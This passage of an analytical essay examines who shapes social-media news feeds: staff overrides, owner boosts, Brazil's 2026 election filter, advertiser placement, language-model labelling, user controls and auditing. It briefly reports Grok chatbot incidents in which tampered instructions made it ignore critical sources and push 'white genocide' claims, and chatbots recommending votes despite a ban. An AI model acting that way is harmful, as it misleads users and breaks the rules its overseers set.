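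### Wrong labels and unread articles

A recommender can vary viewpoints only if they are labelled, and the usual shortcut is to label each article by its publisher. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) gave American participants ranked lists of articles about the same event, so that the articles did not differ in subject, and assigned each article the political rating that Ground News gives its outlet. That is practical for an experiment, but a conservative newspaper may publish a liberal columnist, and most outlets' reports on a bridge closure have no political leaning. A feed could also alternate between left-wing and right-wing outlets and still show the same agency report repeatedly.

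Labelling each article separately brings errors of its own, and even random errors make an unbalanced feed look more balanced than it is. If software assigns the right party to 80% of articles and divides its mistakes evenly between the other two, the feed with shares of 70%, 20% and 10% appears to have 59%, 24% and 17%. The pool appears to have 45%, 31% and 24%. The measured divergence therefore falls from 0.03 to about 0.014. An auditor can correct for this by having people check a sample, provided they agree on the labels.

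Even perfect labels would describe only what the system offers. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined records from a mobile news app from January to June 2026, covering 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. Among the 251 users with enough activity to compare, clicks were more concentrated on a few categories than recommendations were. The gap was 0.082 on an index that adds up the squares of the categories' shares. That is about the difference between someone who divides their reading evenly among four categories (0.25) and someone who divides it evenly among three (0.33).

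Part of the original difference arose only because people click on far fewer articles than a system recommends, and a smaller set looks less varied. Park therefore randomly cut each user's recommendations to match their number of clicks before comparing the two. The gap shrank but did not disappear.

Many of the clicks had little to do with the recommended list. Where Park could compare a click with that day's list, the clicked article was on the list only 11.3% of the time. The expected rate for lists drawn from the same day's recommended articles was 9.1%. People also reached articles through headlines, category pages, notifications and search. The records do not show whether they saw the list before clicking, or how much of an article they read afterwards.

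X may soon have better evidence of whether people read the articles in their feeds. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), Musk said in October 2026 that the company was developing models to predict viewing time and whether people finish reading. A designer could use such predictions to check whether readers finish the opposing article in a varied feed or scroll past it. But if the same predictions also decide the ranking, X will rank lower the articles that people are least likely to finish, and these may well include unwelcome arguments.

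## Judgement calls by staff, owners, governments and language models

Ranking weights and diversity corrections apply to every post alike unless someone intervenes. An employee can demote a single story, an owner can order a change overnight, and a court can require a new filter for a campaign. Platforms have also begun to use language models for some of these judgements.

### Employees who can overrule the ranking

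Bozdag collected other early interventions besides Google's manual demotions and lists of exempt sites. Search firms adjusted the results for particular keywords, and Facebook users accused the company of labelling links to a political activism site as spam. When Facebook blamed a reviewer for removing a page, it did not reveal the criteria the reviewer should have followed, so outsiders could not tell whether the reviewer had been careless or the rule was bad.

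X has since tried to make its reviewers more consistent. X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), filed with Brazil's electoral court, describes the method. Reviewers used to compare a post with the policy and decide at once. Increasingly, they now answer a fixed series of questions and compare the post with others that reviewers have already judged. This should help reviewers apply the same rule more consistently, but if an earlier judgement was wrong, they may all repeat the error.

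Staff can also push posts up. In January 2023 Forbes reported, from internal documents, that employees of TikTok and ByteDance could "heat" a video, giving it a chosen number of views regardless of what the recommender predicted. Heated videos made up 1–2% of daily views. The company used the tool to attract influencers and brands, but some employees had heated their own videos or those of people close to them. Viewers could not tell heated videos from ordinary recommendations.

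Overriding a ranking can be right. A model trained on past reactions has no information about a dam that has just failed, so an employee who moves the evacuation notice to the top is doing what a good editor would do.

Facebook's handling of a *New York Post* story about Joe Biden's son Hunter is harder to judge. In October 2020, three weeks before the American presidential election, Facebook demoted the story while it waited for fact-checkers. The FBI had warned the company about a possible Russian operation. In August 2024 Zuckerberg told a congressional committee that the story had not been Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have demoted it. Caution was defensible when nobody at the company knew where the material came from, but the admission came almost four years after the vote, too late to restore the exposure the story had lost.

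### Emergency measures around an election

Facebook had prepared a larger set of changes that staff called "break glass" measures for the same election. According to the *New York Times*, Zuckerberg agreed after polling day to give more weight to a secret internal score for the quality of news publishers. This increased the exposure of outlets such as CNN and NPR and reduced that of highly partisan sites. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but the company said it had always intended the change to be temporary. Facebook relaxed many of the emergency measures, then brought some back on 6 January 2021, when rioters stormed the Capitol.

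Facebook needed a reason to reduce the score's weight again if the score had made the feed better in November. If the score was too crude to keep, publishers deserved to know it was affecting them and to have a chance to contest it. Facebook could avoid both arguments because hardly anyone outside the company knew about the change at the time.

X announced in advance some of its arrangements for Brazil's October 2026 election. X Brasil lists a rehearsal for the teams involved, urgent channels staffed day and night, and tags that record which policy staff applied in each action. The tags are the most useful of these for later review because they would let X count how often it used each policy during the campaign.

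### The owner's own posts

In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk was angry because his tweet about the Super Bowl had drawn far fewer views than one by President Biden. By its account, about 80 engineers worked on the problem, and Twitter then let Musk's tweets bypass its filters and multiplied their scores by 1,000. Musk denied that his tweets had received more than normal exposure and said a fault had kept many of them from his followers. Platformer relied on interviews and internal documents, which are good evidence, but outsiders could not check the code because Twitter had not yet published any.

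A multiplier of that size outweighs personalisation. Under the August 2026 weights, the photograph of the reopened swimming pool scored 0.077 for one reader, so a multiplier of 1,000 would raise its score to 77. A post that the same reader was certain to like, answer, share and act on in every other way listed in the table of weights would score about 43, not counting viewing time.

The code that Twitter released the next month also sorted authors into groups for measurement, and one group contained only Musk. Twitter said it used the labels only for statistics, and it removed them. The labels did not raise anyone's score. But when a company tracks how each experiment affects its owner's figures, engineers have a reason to abandon changes that lower them, even if he never asks them to.

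Later figures are harder to interpret. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic (2024) found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238% after 13 July 2024, more than for the other prominent accounts they examined. A deliberate boost is one possible explanation, but on 13 July a gunman also wounded Donald Trump and Musk endorsed him for president, which would have drawn readers to Musk without any change to the algorithm.

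### New owners for TikTok's American feed

The people in charge of a recommender can also change while the app looks the same. Under the deal that closed in January 2026, the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each took 15% of the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States. ByteDance kept 19.9%, and other investors hold the rest. The joint venture announced that it would retrain the recommender on American users' data, keep it in Oracle's cloud and set the service's moderation policies. ByteDance's companies kept the advertising and shopping businesses.

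Retraining can alter a feed even if none of the new owners has a political aim. A model trained only on people in the United States has less data on Portuguese-language videos than one also trained on viewers in Brazil, so a Brazilian family in Boston might be shown fewer of these videos, or worse ones. The company could test this conjecture by running the old and new models on the same candidate videos and comparing the videos they recommend.

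Soon after the transfer, users complained that videos critical of the Trump administration were getting no views. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review. Either a power failure or deliberate suppression could leave a video with zero views. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know whether non-political videos, such as those about cooking, got no views as often in the same hours, and how the feed had treated similar political videos before the transfer.

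### Brazil's rule against recommending candidates

Governments often ask platforms to remove particular material. Bozdag cites a Delhi court that ordered 22 sites to take down "anti-religious" or "anti-social" content and report on their compliance. For the 2026 elections, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court required every service with a recommendation system to stop recommending candidates' profiles and posts, according to The Brazilian Report.

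X complied by using a filter called Brazil2026ElectionFilter, which it published in its 2026 repository. JOPR found the relevant legal provision quoted in a comment above the code. The filter removes candidates' registered accounts and all their posts from the "For You" feed of anyone who does not follow those accounts. X Brasil said the filter took effect on 14 August and would apply until the runoff on 25 October. The posts stayed on the candidates' profiles.

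Brazilian electoral law limits exposure during a campaign and requires it to be accounted for, and the court did not want a recommender to provide it for free. Renata Gil, the judge who directs the court's international affairs, told The Brazilian Report that the court objects only to artificial distribution, not to voluntary choices. Sarah B. Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, called the filter "censorship". That word is too strong because the filter deletes nothing, though it still affects who can find an audience.

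Suppose a senator has a million followers, a challenger has 5,000, and the recommender would show each of them to 200,000 strangers if the filter did not exclude them. If all their followers see the posts, the senator reaches about six times as many people as the challenger without the filter and 200 times as many with it. The challenger cannot buy ads on X to make up for the lost reach, because X bans political advertising in Brazil even though the law allows candidates to pay for promotion.

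The filter also covers only the candidates' own accounts. The system can still recommend a popular commentator who supports the senator, or an anonymous account that insults the challenger. Strangers may therefore see what others say about a candidate without seeing the candidate's answer.

In its favour, the rule applies equally to every party and makes it harder for a company to quietly help a preferred candidate. Officials in President Lula's government feared that the US government would use its ties with technology companies to get feeds to favour Lula's rival, Flávio Bolsonaro. A ban on recommending either man's account removes one way of doing this, but a company could still favour the accounts of Bolsonaro's supporters.

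Applying the rule also proved difficult. By 26 August X had breached it and updated its algorithm, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Após descumprir regra, X atualiza algoritmo* (2026). Two days later a judge demanded an explanation, according to the newspaper's *André Mendonça exige explicações do X sobre falhas no filtro de candidatos* (2026). An AI-written summary in the OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Demands X Explain Algorithmic Bias in Candidate Recommendations* (2026) reports that the algorithm had excluded more than 1,500 accounts. The rule required exclusion, so this figure is not a reliable count of the filter's failures.

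An incomplete filter can be less fair than no filter. If the list includes the challenger's account but not the senator's, only the senator still reaches the 200,000 strangers. X had started with a provisional list because candidates could still register, and planned to replace it with the final one.

On 31 August, according to Jornal de Brasília's *X aponta lacunas em regra do TSE sobre exclusão de candidatos* (2026), X argued that the rule had gaps and asked the court to suspend it. On 23 October, two days before the runoff, the court gave Meta and X a day to explain their handling of AI and political content after Lula's campaign alleged bias, according to Santos's *Meta and X Get 24 Hours to Explain Feeds* (2026). A candidate's allegation is weak evidence of bias, but a company can hardly answer it properly in a day unless it has already been recording what its feed shows users.

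X Brasil deals with the court, but it states that it has no technical or legal means of intervening in X's operation and that only the companies that run X can do so. Its lawyers check that an order is authentic, establish what it covers and where it applies, note the deadline and register it. They then pass it to the operating teams and send the court proof once those teams have acted. If the lawyers or the operating teams make a mistake, the filter may comply with the order on paper without changing the feed as the order requires.

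### What advertisers want to appear beside

Advertisers rarely need to ask X to move a post, because X has built their usual preferences into the feed. JOPR found that the default advertising module in the August 2026 code divides the ranked posts by whether they are safe for brands and places safe ones around advertisements.

Suppose the ranker puts a report on a massacre first, followed by posts on the swimming pool, a football result and a recipe. If an advertisement is due in second place and needs a safe post on either side, the module might put the pool first, the football result third and the report below them, even though the reader's predicted interest in the report has not changed.

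According to the notes to *the algorithm*, X's older repository, the platform's visibility filters exist partly to protect revenue and may lower a post's rank instead of removing it. The code shows that protecting revenue can affect ordinary posts, but not how much exposure serious news loses as a result. X could measure that loss by comparing the order of posts before and after the advertising module runs.

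News publishers faced a similar problem on their own sites in early 2020. Many advertisers' keyword blocklists kept their ads off articles that mentioned the coronavirus, just when people most wanted to read them. The publishers lost income but could still keep those articles at the top of the page, whereas a feed may also rank them lower.

Advertisers can also apply pressure openly, as when more than 1,000 of them paused their spending on Facebook in July 2020 over hate speech. They are entitled to choose where they spend, and readers may benefit if the company responds by enforcing its rules. But advertisers' interest in a calm setting can conflict with citizens' interest in knowing about a massacre. For ordinary brand safety, a less intrusive solution is to move the advertisement down to the first place between two suitable posts. The order of the posts would stay the same, and the company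 would bear the cost of showing the advertisement later or not at all.

### Language models that label, filter and rank

The name Grok covers models that do different jobs on X. X adapted the code of its 2026 ranking model from Grok-1, a language model that xAI had released openly. But the ranking model only predicts reactions to each post and does not write an opinion of it, as a chatbot might.

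Other Grok models do read posts and label them. Bekavac and Mayer note that X has not published the prompts these models follow. X Brasil describes labelling by language models as part of the company's defences against rule-breaking. In November 2026, X introduced labels for posts that fish for replies, extending the models' role from safety to the quality of a conversation.

Software can label far more posts than people can. X has more than a thousand human reviewers. If each of them checked 500 posts a day, they would cover about 500,000, or one in a thousand of the 500 million posted each day. But reviewers err in different directions, so some of their mistakes cancel out across many posts. A single model tends to repeat the same mistake on every similar post until someone corrects it.

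Changing a model's written instructions can also alter all its answers at once. In February 2025, users found that the Grok chatbot had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said an employee had made the change without approval, and reversed it. In May the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to another unauthorised change, then promised to publish the instructions and require a review before anyone altered them. The incidents show how easily one person could tamper with the labels in the feed where nobody else has to approve the wording of the instructions, though both concerned the chatbot's answers and are not evidence that anyone has done so.

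Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was "working on merging LLMs [large language models] with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads, in a statement that Bekavac and Mayer quote from the company's results for the last quarter of 2025. It is unclear from the statement whether the models would describe posts for the existing ranker, choose between posts themselves or do both.

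News organisations that use such models face a related loss of control. Voinea (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Gatekeeping in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if a newspaper filters readers' contributions with another company's model, the supplier becomes an indirect gatekeeper. The article reviews ideas and does not measure how often this happens. Still, an update by the supplier could change which contributions the newspaper accepts without an editor's decision.

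### Measured bias in what models select

AI search systems choose news sources when they cite them in answers. Kai-Cheng Yang (2025) examined more than 366,000 citations in answers from systems by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. About 9% pointed to news outlets. Most of these news citations went to a small number of outlets. The selection leaned liberal and rarely included outlets with low credibility.

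The models' own preferences are only one possible cause of these citation figures. Some publishers block the software that collects pages, and others put their articles behind paywalls. The questions people asked may also have favoured certain outlets. A newspaper that gets few citations loses exposure whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on which explanation is right.

Experiments can isolate the effect of a source's name by changing only the name attached to a text. Khan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from six companies and found that several consistently favoured information from particular sources. This preference could outweigh the content itself and persisted when the researchers told the models to avoid it. Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with thousands of short texts. The models gave similar ratings when the texts had no named author.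 When the researchers attributed the same texts to a Chinese person, the ratings fell, even those from a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Nikhil Sharma, Kenton Murray and Ziang Xiao (2025) gave language models documents in several languages and found that the models favoured those in the language of the question or, if there were none, those in widely used languages. Someone who asks in Sorbian about a local flood might therefore get an answer based on an English report, even if a Czech one contained more detail.

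None of these studies tested the labels that Grok attaches to posts on X, so they don't show whether the feed has inherited the same biases. X could check by having Grok label the same posts under different authors' names. Where a label should depend only on the text, as with violence or subject matter, the safest design is to withhold the author's name from the model. A spam label can't depend only on the text, because the account's behaviour is part of the evidence.

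A rule on what language models may recommend does not guarantee compliance. Brazil's electoral court barred chatbots from recommending a vote, even to a user who asks for advice. For *Boca de IA* (2026), the Rio de Janeiro research institute ITS Rio asked AI systems whom to vote for in March 2026, before the rule took effect, and again in May, with seven systems. Rankings of the candidates were more common in the second round. The rule had clearly not stopped the practice, but this doesn't prove that it caused the increase, since the models may have changed and the election was nearer.

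### Controls on stepping in

A platform cannot ban overrides without also preventing its staff from raising an evacuation notice. It can make them harder to abuse and easier to review:

| Control | What it requires | What it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Written grounds | A reason under an existing rule, with the posts and places affected | An employee heating a friend's video, or a multiplier for the owner alone |
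| Log | Who changed what, when and by how much, in a record they cannot edit | Whether anyone at TikTok had demoted political videos during the power failure |
| Expiry date | The change lapses unless somebody renews it with reasons | Facebook's demotion of the *New York Post* story continuing without a finding |
| Second approval | Agreement from someone in another department | The unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions |
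| Publication | A dated public notice of the change and its purpose | Facebook's use of a secret quality score for publishers |

Requiring a second person to approve changes is weak protection against an owner who can dismiss that person. The software could automatically send an outside auditor the log entry for any change that affects the owner's posts or those of a politician he supports. The owner could still order such a change, but the auditor would know about it.

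An emergency measure with an expiry date may lapse just before it is needed again, as Facebook's experience in January 2021 suggests. Reviewing the measure a few days before it expires, with the option to renew it publicly, would reduce that risk. In a real emergency, one employee should be able to act alone, provided that the change ends within hours if nobody else approves it.

Publishing source code is only a partial substitute for publishing a dated log of interventions. Even if X kept to the four-week schedule that Musk promised, an engineer could add a boost on a Friday and remove it on Monday without it appearing in any release. A log would record the boost. For spam rules, the company could disclose at once that a rule had changed and why, but withhold the details that would help spammers evade it.

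Brazil's filter had most of these controls, including written grounds, an end date, public code and the backing of a court. The list of accounts still had gaps, which a daily automatic comparison between the court's list and the accounts the filter was removing would have found much sooner. Procedure also cannot settle whether it was fair to deprive an unknown challenger of recommendations. People could debate that question only because the rule was public.

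A company can apply the same controls to a language model by treating a change in the model's instructions as an override. Before using the new instructions, staff would test them on a fixed set of posts that people have already labelled, in widely and less widely spoken languages, and compare the errors with those made under the old instructions. They would also keep the old instructions so that they could restore them within minutes.

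Suppose an employee wanted to rank the local newspaper's comparison of council candidates higher in residents' feeds. In the log, the employee might cite a published rule on local election information and limit the change to the town. The employee would also record that each resident should see the article once among the first ten posts, and that the change would end when the polls close. Someone outside the team that deals with publishers would approve it, and the platform would publish the notice the same day. A rival newspaper with a better comparison, or a candidate the article left out, could then object while there was still time to change the decision.

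## Giving users a choice of feed and an explanation

A public notice lets a rival newspaper or a candidate object to an override, but readers still get whatever feed the company chooses. Platforms could instead let readers change their own feeds. If readers had full control, nobody would need to agree on one standard for selecting posts, because each person could apply their own. Existing controls fall well short of that, mainly because most act late in the system, and a setting that reorders posts cannot bring back one the system never retrieved.

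### What each control can reach

| Control | Barrier it can remove | Barrier that stays |
|---|---|---|
| Following and muting | A followed account's posts become candidates; muting clears space for others | The reader must know the account exists, and ranking can still bury its posts |
| "Not interested" button | Crowding by a subject the reader is tired of | It gives no hint of what she would rather see |
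| Topic settings | The lack of any record of a new interest | Her subject may not be on the company's list |
| Chronological feed | Low predicted engagement | It leaves out strangers' posts, and frequent posters push others down |
| Feed made by a third party | The platform's own retrieval and ranking, if the outsider can search all posts | Posts the platform removed or never had |
| AI agent | Gaps in the platform's collection, if the agent can search elsewhere | Sites that block the agent, and anything she did not think to ask for |

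A resident who has never seen a post about the council has nothing to mark "not interested" and no reason to follow the local newspaper. A topic setting for local politics could help her, but only if the system uses it when it retrieves posts. Many outside tools cannot affect retrieval. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) point out in *Agentic AI* that browser extensions re-sort a list the platform has already assembled and have no access to the other posts it considered.

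### Testing the "not interested" button

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, measured how feedback changes a TikTok feed. They ran automated accounts in the mobile app and copied one account's viewing history to several new ones, so that they started out alike. Each copy then responded differently to the next 200 videos. In a first test, all the accounts had a history of watching cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them and 16% for accounts that skipped them. For accounts that marked each one "not interested", it fell to 4.75%, about the same as for an account with no history.

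The researchers then repeated the comparison five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button reduced the subject more than skipping did in ten of the 15 runs, and the other five showed no clear difference. In a final stage, some accounts went back to watching the subject. Of the 15 that had skipped it, 11 received significantly more of it than copies that kept skipping, compared with five of the 15 that had used the button.

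When a feed brings back a subject that a user had asked to avoid, whether that is a fault depends on the person. Someone who avoided cooking videos during a diet may have changed her mind. Someone trying to give up gambling may be watching betting videos against her better judgement, and would want her earlier instruction to hold. The software receives the same signal from both, so it would do better to ask whether they want the subject back.

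The European Commission's complaint that TikTok's button stops working after a while is compatible with these results. The test accounts used the button on every video they recognised as being about the subject, which few people would do, and Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would get the same effect. The button is also hard to find, since users have to open the share menu or press and hold the video. The experiment therefore measures what the button can do for a persistent user who knows where it is.

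Topic settings can also conflict with behaviour. ADL's *Feed Inputs*, a design guide from an American anti-hate organisation, warns that what people do in a feed can override the topics they selected, and recommends giving the selected topics priority. Applying that rule strictly would help the gambler but annoy someone who selected "football" four years ago and has since forgotten. The guide therefore recommends settings that people can easily find and edit.

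People may not notice when a control does nothing. In *The Illusion of Control*, by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, participants were more satisfied with a feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the results surprised them, they often blamed themselves. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, with 762 Americans and a "popularity" slider that actually shuffled the posts. Satisfaction rose only slightly, and only among people who used the slider. This makes it less likely that fake controls would keep many people happy, but a company still cannot show that a setting works by reporting that users like it.

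Hsu and colleagues add that platforms rarely document exactly what their settings do or give people an easy way to check. A preview could solve this by showing users which posts a change would add or remove before they confirm it. Participants in the study of *Bonsai* (2025), a system that builds feeds from plain-language requests, wanted to see how their choices affected the result.

### Who changes the default

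In 2026, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones. The preference for chronological feeds is also strongly linked to age, according to Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026).

Heavy users may come to like the algorithm as they adapt to it, as Sky TG24 suggests, or people who already like ranked feeds may spend more time on them. The feed may also cause some of the heavy use. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that moving users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed increased their engagement. A single poll cannot separate these explanations. It may also exaggerate the divide between people who prefer chronological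 feeds and people who prefer ranked ones. In an earlier YouGov poll, 76% called chronological display a good idea and 48% said the same of algorithmic display, so at least 24% approved of both.

Stating a preference takes less effort than changing a setting. Figures on how many people use feed controls are scarce, but American lawsuits have made public companies' internal data on other optional tools. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, report that very few minors, often less than 2%, adopted safety features such as screen-time tools and parental controls on Meta's services and TikTok. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. Adults choosing a feed may behave differently from teenagers deciding whether to limit their own use. The tools' design may also have kept adoption low, since TikTok's leadership at first required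 that new screen-time tools reduce usage by no more than 5%.

Telling people about settings may not be enough to get them to use them. Hsu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Facebook users took a tour of the available controls and appreciated it, but declined to change most of them. Companies also cannot assume that younger users will work things out for themselves. Chung (2026) argues in *Confident kids, cautious elders* that young people are more confident than older people that they understand algorithms, but do not know more. People may keep default settings even when money is at stake. Gamba and colleagues cite research on automated investment services in which people who had previously held only shares stayed at the default of 50%.

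Suppose 1,000 people have the preferences in YouGov's 2026 poll, so that 460 prefer a chronological feed and 260 prefer a ranked one. If 5% of those who dislike the default change it, a ranked default leaves 437 people in a feed they like less. A chronological default leaves 247, which is still about a quarter of the group.

Asking everyone avoids this problem. A law that Australia passed in November 2026 will require platforms to notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a following-only or an algorithm-driven feed as their default, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). The timing could still favour the algorithm-driven feed, because a new user follows nobody and her following-only feed will be empty when she has to choose. Platforms could ask again after a month, once she follows some accounts and has tried both feeds.

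### Feeds made by outsiders

When a company offers users a choice between two feeds, it still controls both. Bluesky, a social network similar to X, also lets outsiders build feeds. The maker of a custom feed runs a service that selects posts and sends Bluesky an ordered list, and the app displays those posts. People who cannot program can use tools such as Skyfeed and Graze, which let them select posts by topic, keyword, author or emotional tone, according to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026). Unlike a browser extension, a custom feed can include posts that Bluesky's own recommender would not have retrieved for that reader. One person in the town could build a feed of every public post that mentions the council, and her neighbours could subscribe without setting anything up.

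More elaborate tools are not necessarily more tiring to use. In *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025), ten people compared three versions of a feed-building system for Bluesky. They used broad controls to set the feed's direction, buttons on individual posts to refine it and filters to remove content. Their experience depended more on whether they could check and correct the result than on how many controls they had. Ten participants are enough to find design problems but not to predict how the public would behave.

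On a large platform, this arrangement is called middleware, or decoupling. Other companies' recommenders select from the posts the platform stores. Supporters hope recommenders would then compete for readers, who could pick one that fits their values without leaving the network their friends use. Helberger's liberal and deliberative recommenders could both run on the same network.

Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke (2025), in *Decoupled Recommender Systems*, simulated how a choice of recommender affects users with minority tastes. They took 600 users from the MovieLens film data and, for a tenth of them, exaggerated their interest in Westerns. Nine suppliers offered a mixture of films and one offered only Westerns. When a single mainstream recommender served everybody, the fans of Westerns and their supplier both did badly. When the researchers added a recommender for Westerns alone and let dissatisfied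 users switch, the fans gained a lot and other users were hardly affected. The mainstream suppliers lost some business because the system no longer recommended their films to people who did not want them.

Sorbian readers might benefit in the same way from a recommender built for their language. But the simulation assumes that every recommender has access to every item, the condition a platform would be least willing to allow. Its users also had to choose a film every day. In one version, mainstream users who tried the specialist recommender could choose only Westerns, which probably inflated the specialist supplier's gains.

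The simulation leaves out privacy, which is a serious difficulty on a network like Facebook. To personalise a feed, an outside company would need a record of what the reader does. It would also need her friends' posts, including those they shared only with friends, and the friends have not agreed to share them with the company. Running the company's software on the platform's computers would keep the data in one place, but the platform could then decide which software to admit. Public posts raise fewer privacy problems, which is one reason custom feeds suit Bluesky.

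An independent feed service also needs money to run. A service with 100,000 users who each open their feed five times a day would have to produce a billion scores a day if it considered 2,000 posts each time. It could reduce this work by labeling each post once and reusing the labels for everyone, but the feeds would be less personal. Charging a subscription may leave poorer readers with the default feed, while selling advertising gives the service the same reason as the platform to keep people scrolling.

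Critics also fear fragmentation, because people who choose their own recommenders may see fewer of the same stories, which would weaken the civic robustness Lazar describes. But ranked feeds already differ from person to person, and a popular feed for one town could give its residents more in common than they have now. A more worrying effect, which Sunstein predicted, is that people who want to avoid opposing views could choose feeds that leave those views out.

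Decoupling would also create new gatekeepers. If there were 500 recommenders, readers would need a list of them, and whoever ordered that list would influence what millions of people read, because most would probably keep the first one. A political party or a company could run a popular recommender and change its rules after people had stopped paying attention. But dissatisfied readers could switch to another recommender and keep their contacts, which would give them the kind of power over a gatekeeper that Barzilai-Nahon described.

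### Agents that read on the user's behalf

An AI agent could select items for users without their having to choose from a list of recommenders. *Teachable agents for end user empowerment in personalized feed curation* observes that people already try to teach their feeds through strategic clicks, and proposes giving them agents they can teach directly. The resident might ask for "what the council candidates propose, without the quarrels". If the agent can also search the web, it can find material that no feed setting can provide. For example, a Canadian could ask for the news that Meta blocks, and the agent could fetch it from newspapers' own sites.

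The reader would then depend on the agent's judgement. Experiments have found that some language models favour particular sources and widely used languages. An agent's choices are also harder to notice than a feed's, because someone who scrolls past an unwanted post at least learns that it exists, while a summary may not show what the agent rejected. The agent could reduce this problem by keeping a list of the items it considered, with its reason for dropping any it left out.

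Gamba and colleagues ask whether agents will empower users or whether companies will prevent this. They compare four older technologies that were supposed to act for users: ad blockers, platform recommenders, automated investment advisers and spam filters. Volunteers maintained the main list that ad blockers used, and anyone who disagreed with it could copy and change it. Google then restricted what extensions could do in its Chrome browser, citing security and performance. The lists survived, but Chrome could no longer run them in full, though Firefox still could.

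As large email providers replaced shared public blocklists with private spam classifiers, inboxes improved greatly, but outsiders lost most of their ability to challenge the criteria for blocking a sender. Similarly, a reader could be delighted with her agent while the public loses any say in what agents may do.

According to Gamba and colleagues, organised challenges to a dominant company survive when outsiders can observe what they need to know, have infrastructure the company does not control, and can contest decisions through a formal procedure. They find no such procedure in the body that oversees the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to other services. Anyone can propose changes and run their own software, but large technology companies sit on the governing board and user organisations have no formal standing.

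Four cases, all from the United States and Europe, cannot show that agents will follow the same course. Gamba and colleagues also leave open whether email could have improved as much without the loss of public control. But their point about infrastructure applies directly to feeds. An agent can search X only as far as X allows, and a company can restore the retrieval barrier by blocking agents or limiting how many posts they can read. Users would gain much from agents only if platforms gave the agents access to posts outside the ranked feed.

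### What a useful explanation contains

People need some idea of why they are seeing a post before they can choose a sensible remedy. In a 2020 European consultation, 583 answers described the available information about recommendations as insufficient and 58 described it as partly or fully sufficient (Ruohonen, 2023, *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes*). People who answer consultations are more critical than most, but these respondents had specific complaints, often that the information was too vague or too hard to understand.

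EU law now requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommendation systems. These might include predicted replies, the age of a post and whether the reader follows its author. A list of parameters helps researchers and journalists understand the system in general, but readers can't use it to find out why a particular post came third, because the same list applies to every post.

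Meta's *More Control and Context in News Feed* (2021) gave examples of reasons for suggesting a post, such as that the user had recently liked or commented on a basketball page. That is more specific, but it explains only why a basketball post was a candidate, not why it was chosen over the many others that would also have qualified. The stated reason can also be false. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

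A good explanation covers how the post became a candidate, what contributed most to its score, whether anyone intervened and what the reader can change. Suppose the resident asks about the post that calls the swimming pool's users spongers. The platform might give her this empty explanation:

> You are seeing this post because it is popular and similar to posts you have interacted with. We use many signals to show you what matters to you.

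With the invented probabilities from the earlier example, a useful one would be:

> You do not follow this account, but we considered its post because you replied to six posts about the swimming pool this month. We placed it third because we estimated a 5% chance that you would reply, compared with 1% for the photograph of the pool just below it. We thought you were more likely to like the photograph than this post. Without the predicted reply, this post's score would have been below zero. No employee or advertiser changed its position. You can stop predicted replies from affecting your feed, or ask for fewer posts about the pool.

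The empty version could accompany almost any post. She learns from the useful one that the system predicted she would argue, and she can decide whether she wants posts chosen for that reason. The company has to test such an explanation to make sure it is true, because a neural network does not store a list of reasons. It can remove the six replies from her history, run retrieval and ranking again, and see what happens to the post. Doing this for every post would be expensive, but users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) preferred explanations in limited amounts and on request.

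"You replied to similar posts" is a useful explanation, but neither it nor a table of weights justifies counting a reply ten times as much as a like. Political philosophers in Rawls's tradition hold that people who exercise power over others owe them a public justification, meaning reasons that people with different values could accept. If Lazar is right that large platforms govern how people deal with one another, the platforms owe such reasons for their ranking rules. X would have to explain what good it expects from favouring replies, what it found when it tested lower weights, who loses exposure and how users can contest the decision.

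Gamba and colleagues similarly criticize disclosure for describing the current settings but usually leaving out the alternatives the company rejected. They also cite research on investment software in which explanations sometimes increased people's trust without improving their understanding. Platforms should therefore test explanations by asking readers to predict what a change in settings would do, instead of asking whether they feel well informed.

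A reader may also want to know why a post is missing from her feed. A platform could let her enter the link to the flood warning and find out whether it was too old, was never retrieved, scored too low or was removed by a filter. The platform might have to withhold some details about spam checks and the author's account. She could also look up the warning only if she had already heard about it from somebody else.

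## Checking what the system lets through

A reader who asks why one post is missing learns only about that post, not whether the system omits similar posts for everyone else in her town. To find out, somebody has to audit exposure by comparing what the feed showed people with what it could have shown them.

### From a worry to a testable claim

Suppose residents suspect X of hiding local election news. They might mean that the posts never reach their feeds, or that the posts appear so far down that nobody scrolls to them. An auditor needs a claim that data could contradict. One example is that, in the ten days before the vote, the local newspaper supplies a smaller share of the news posts in residents' "For You" feeds than of the news posts that were eligible to appear there. The audit then takes these steps:

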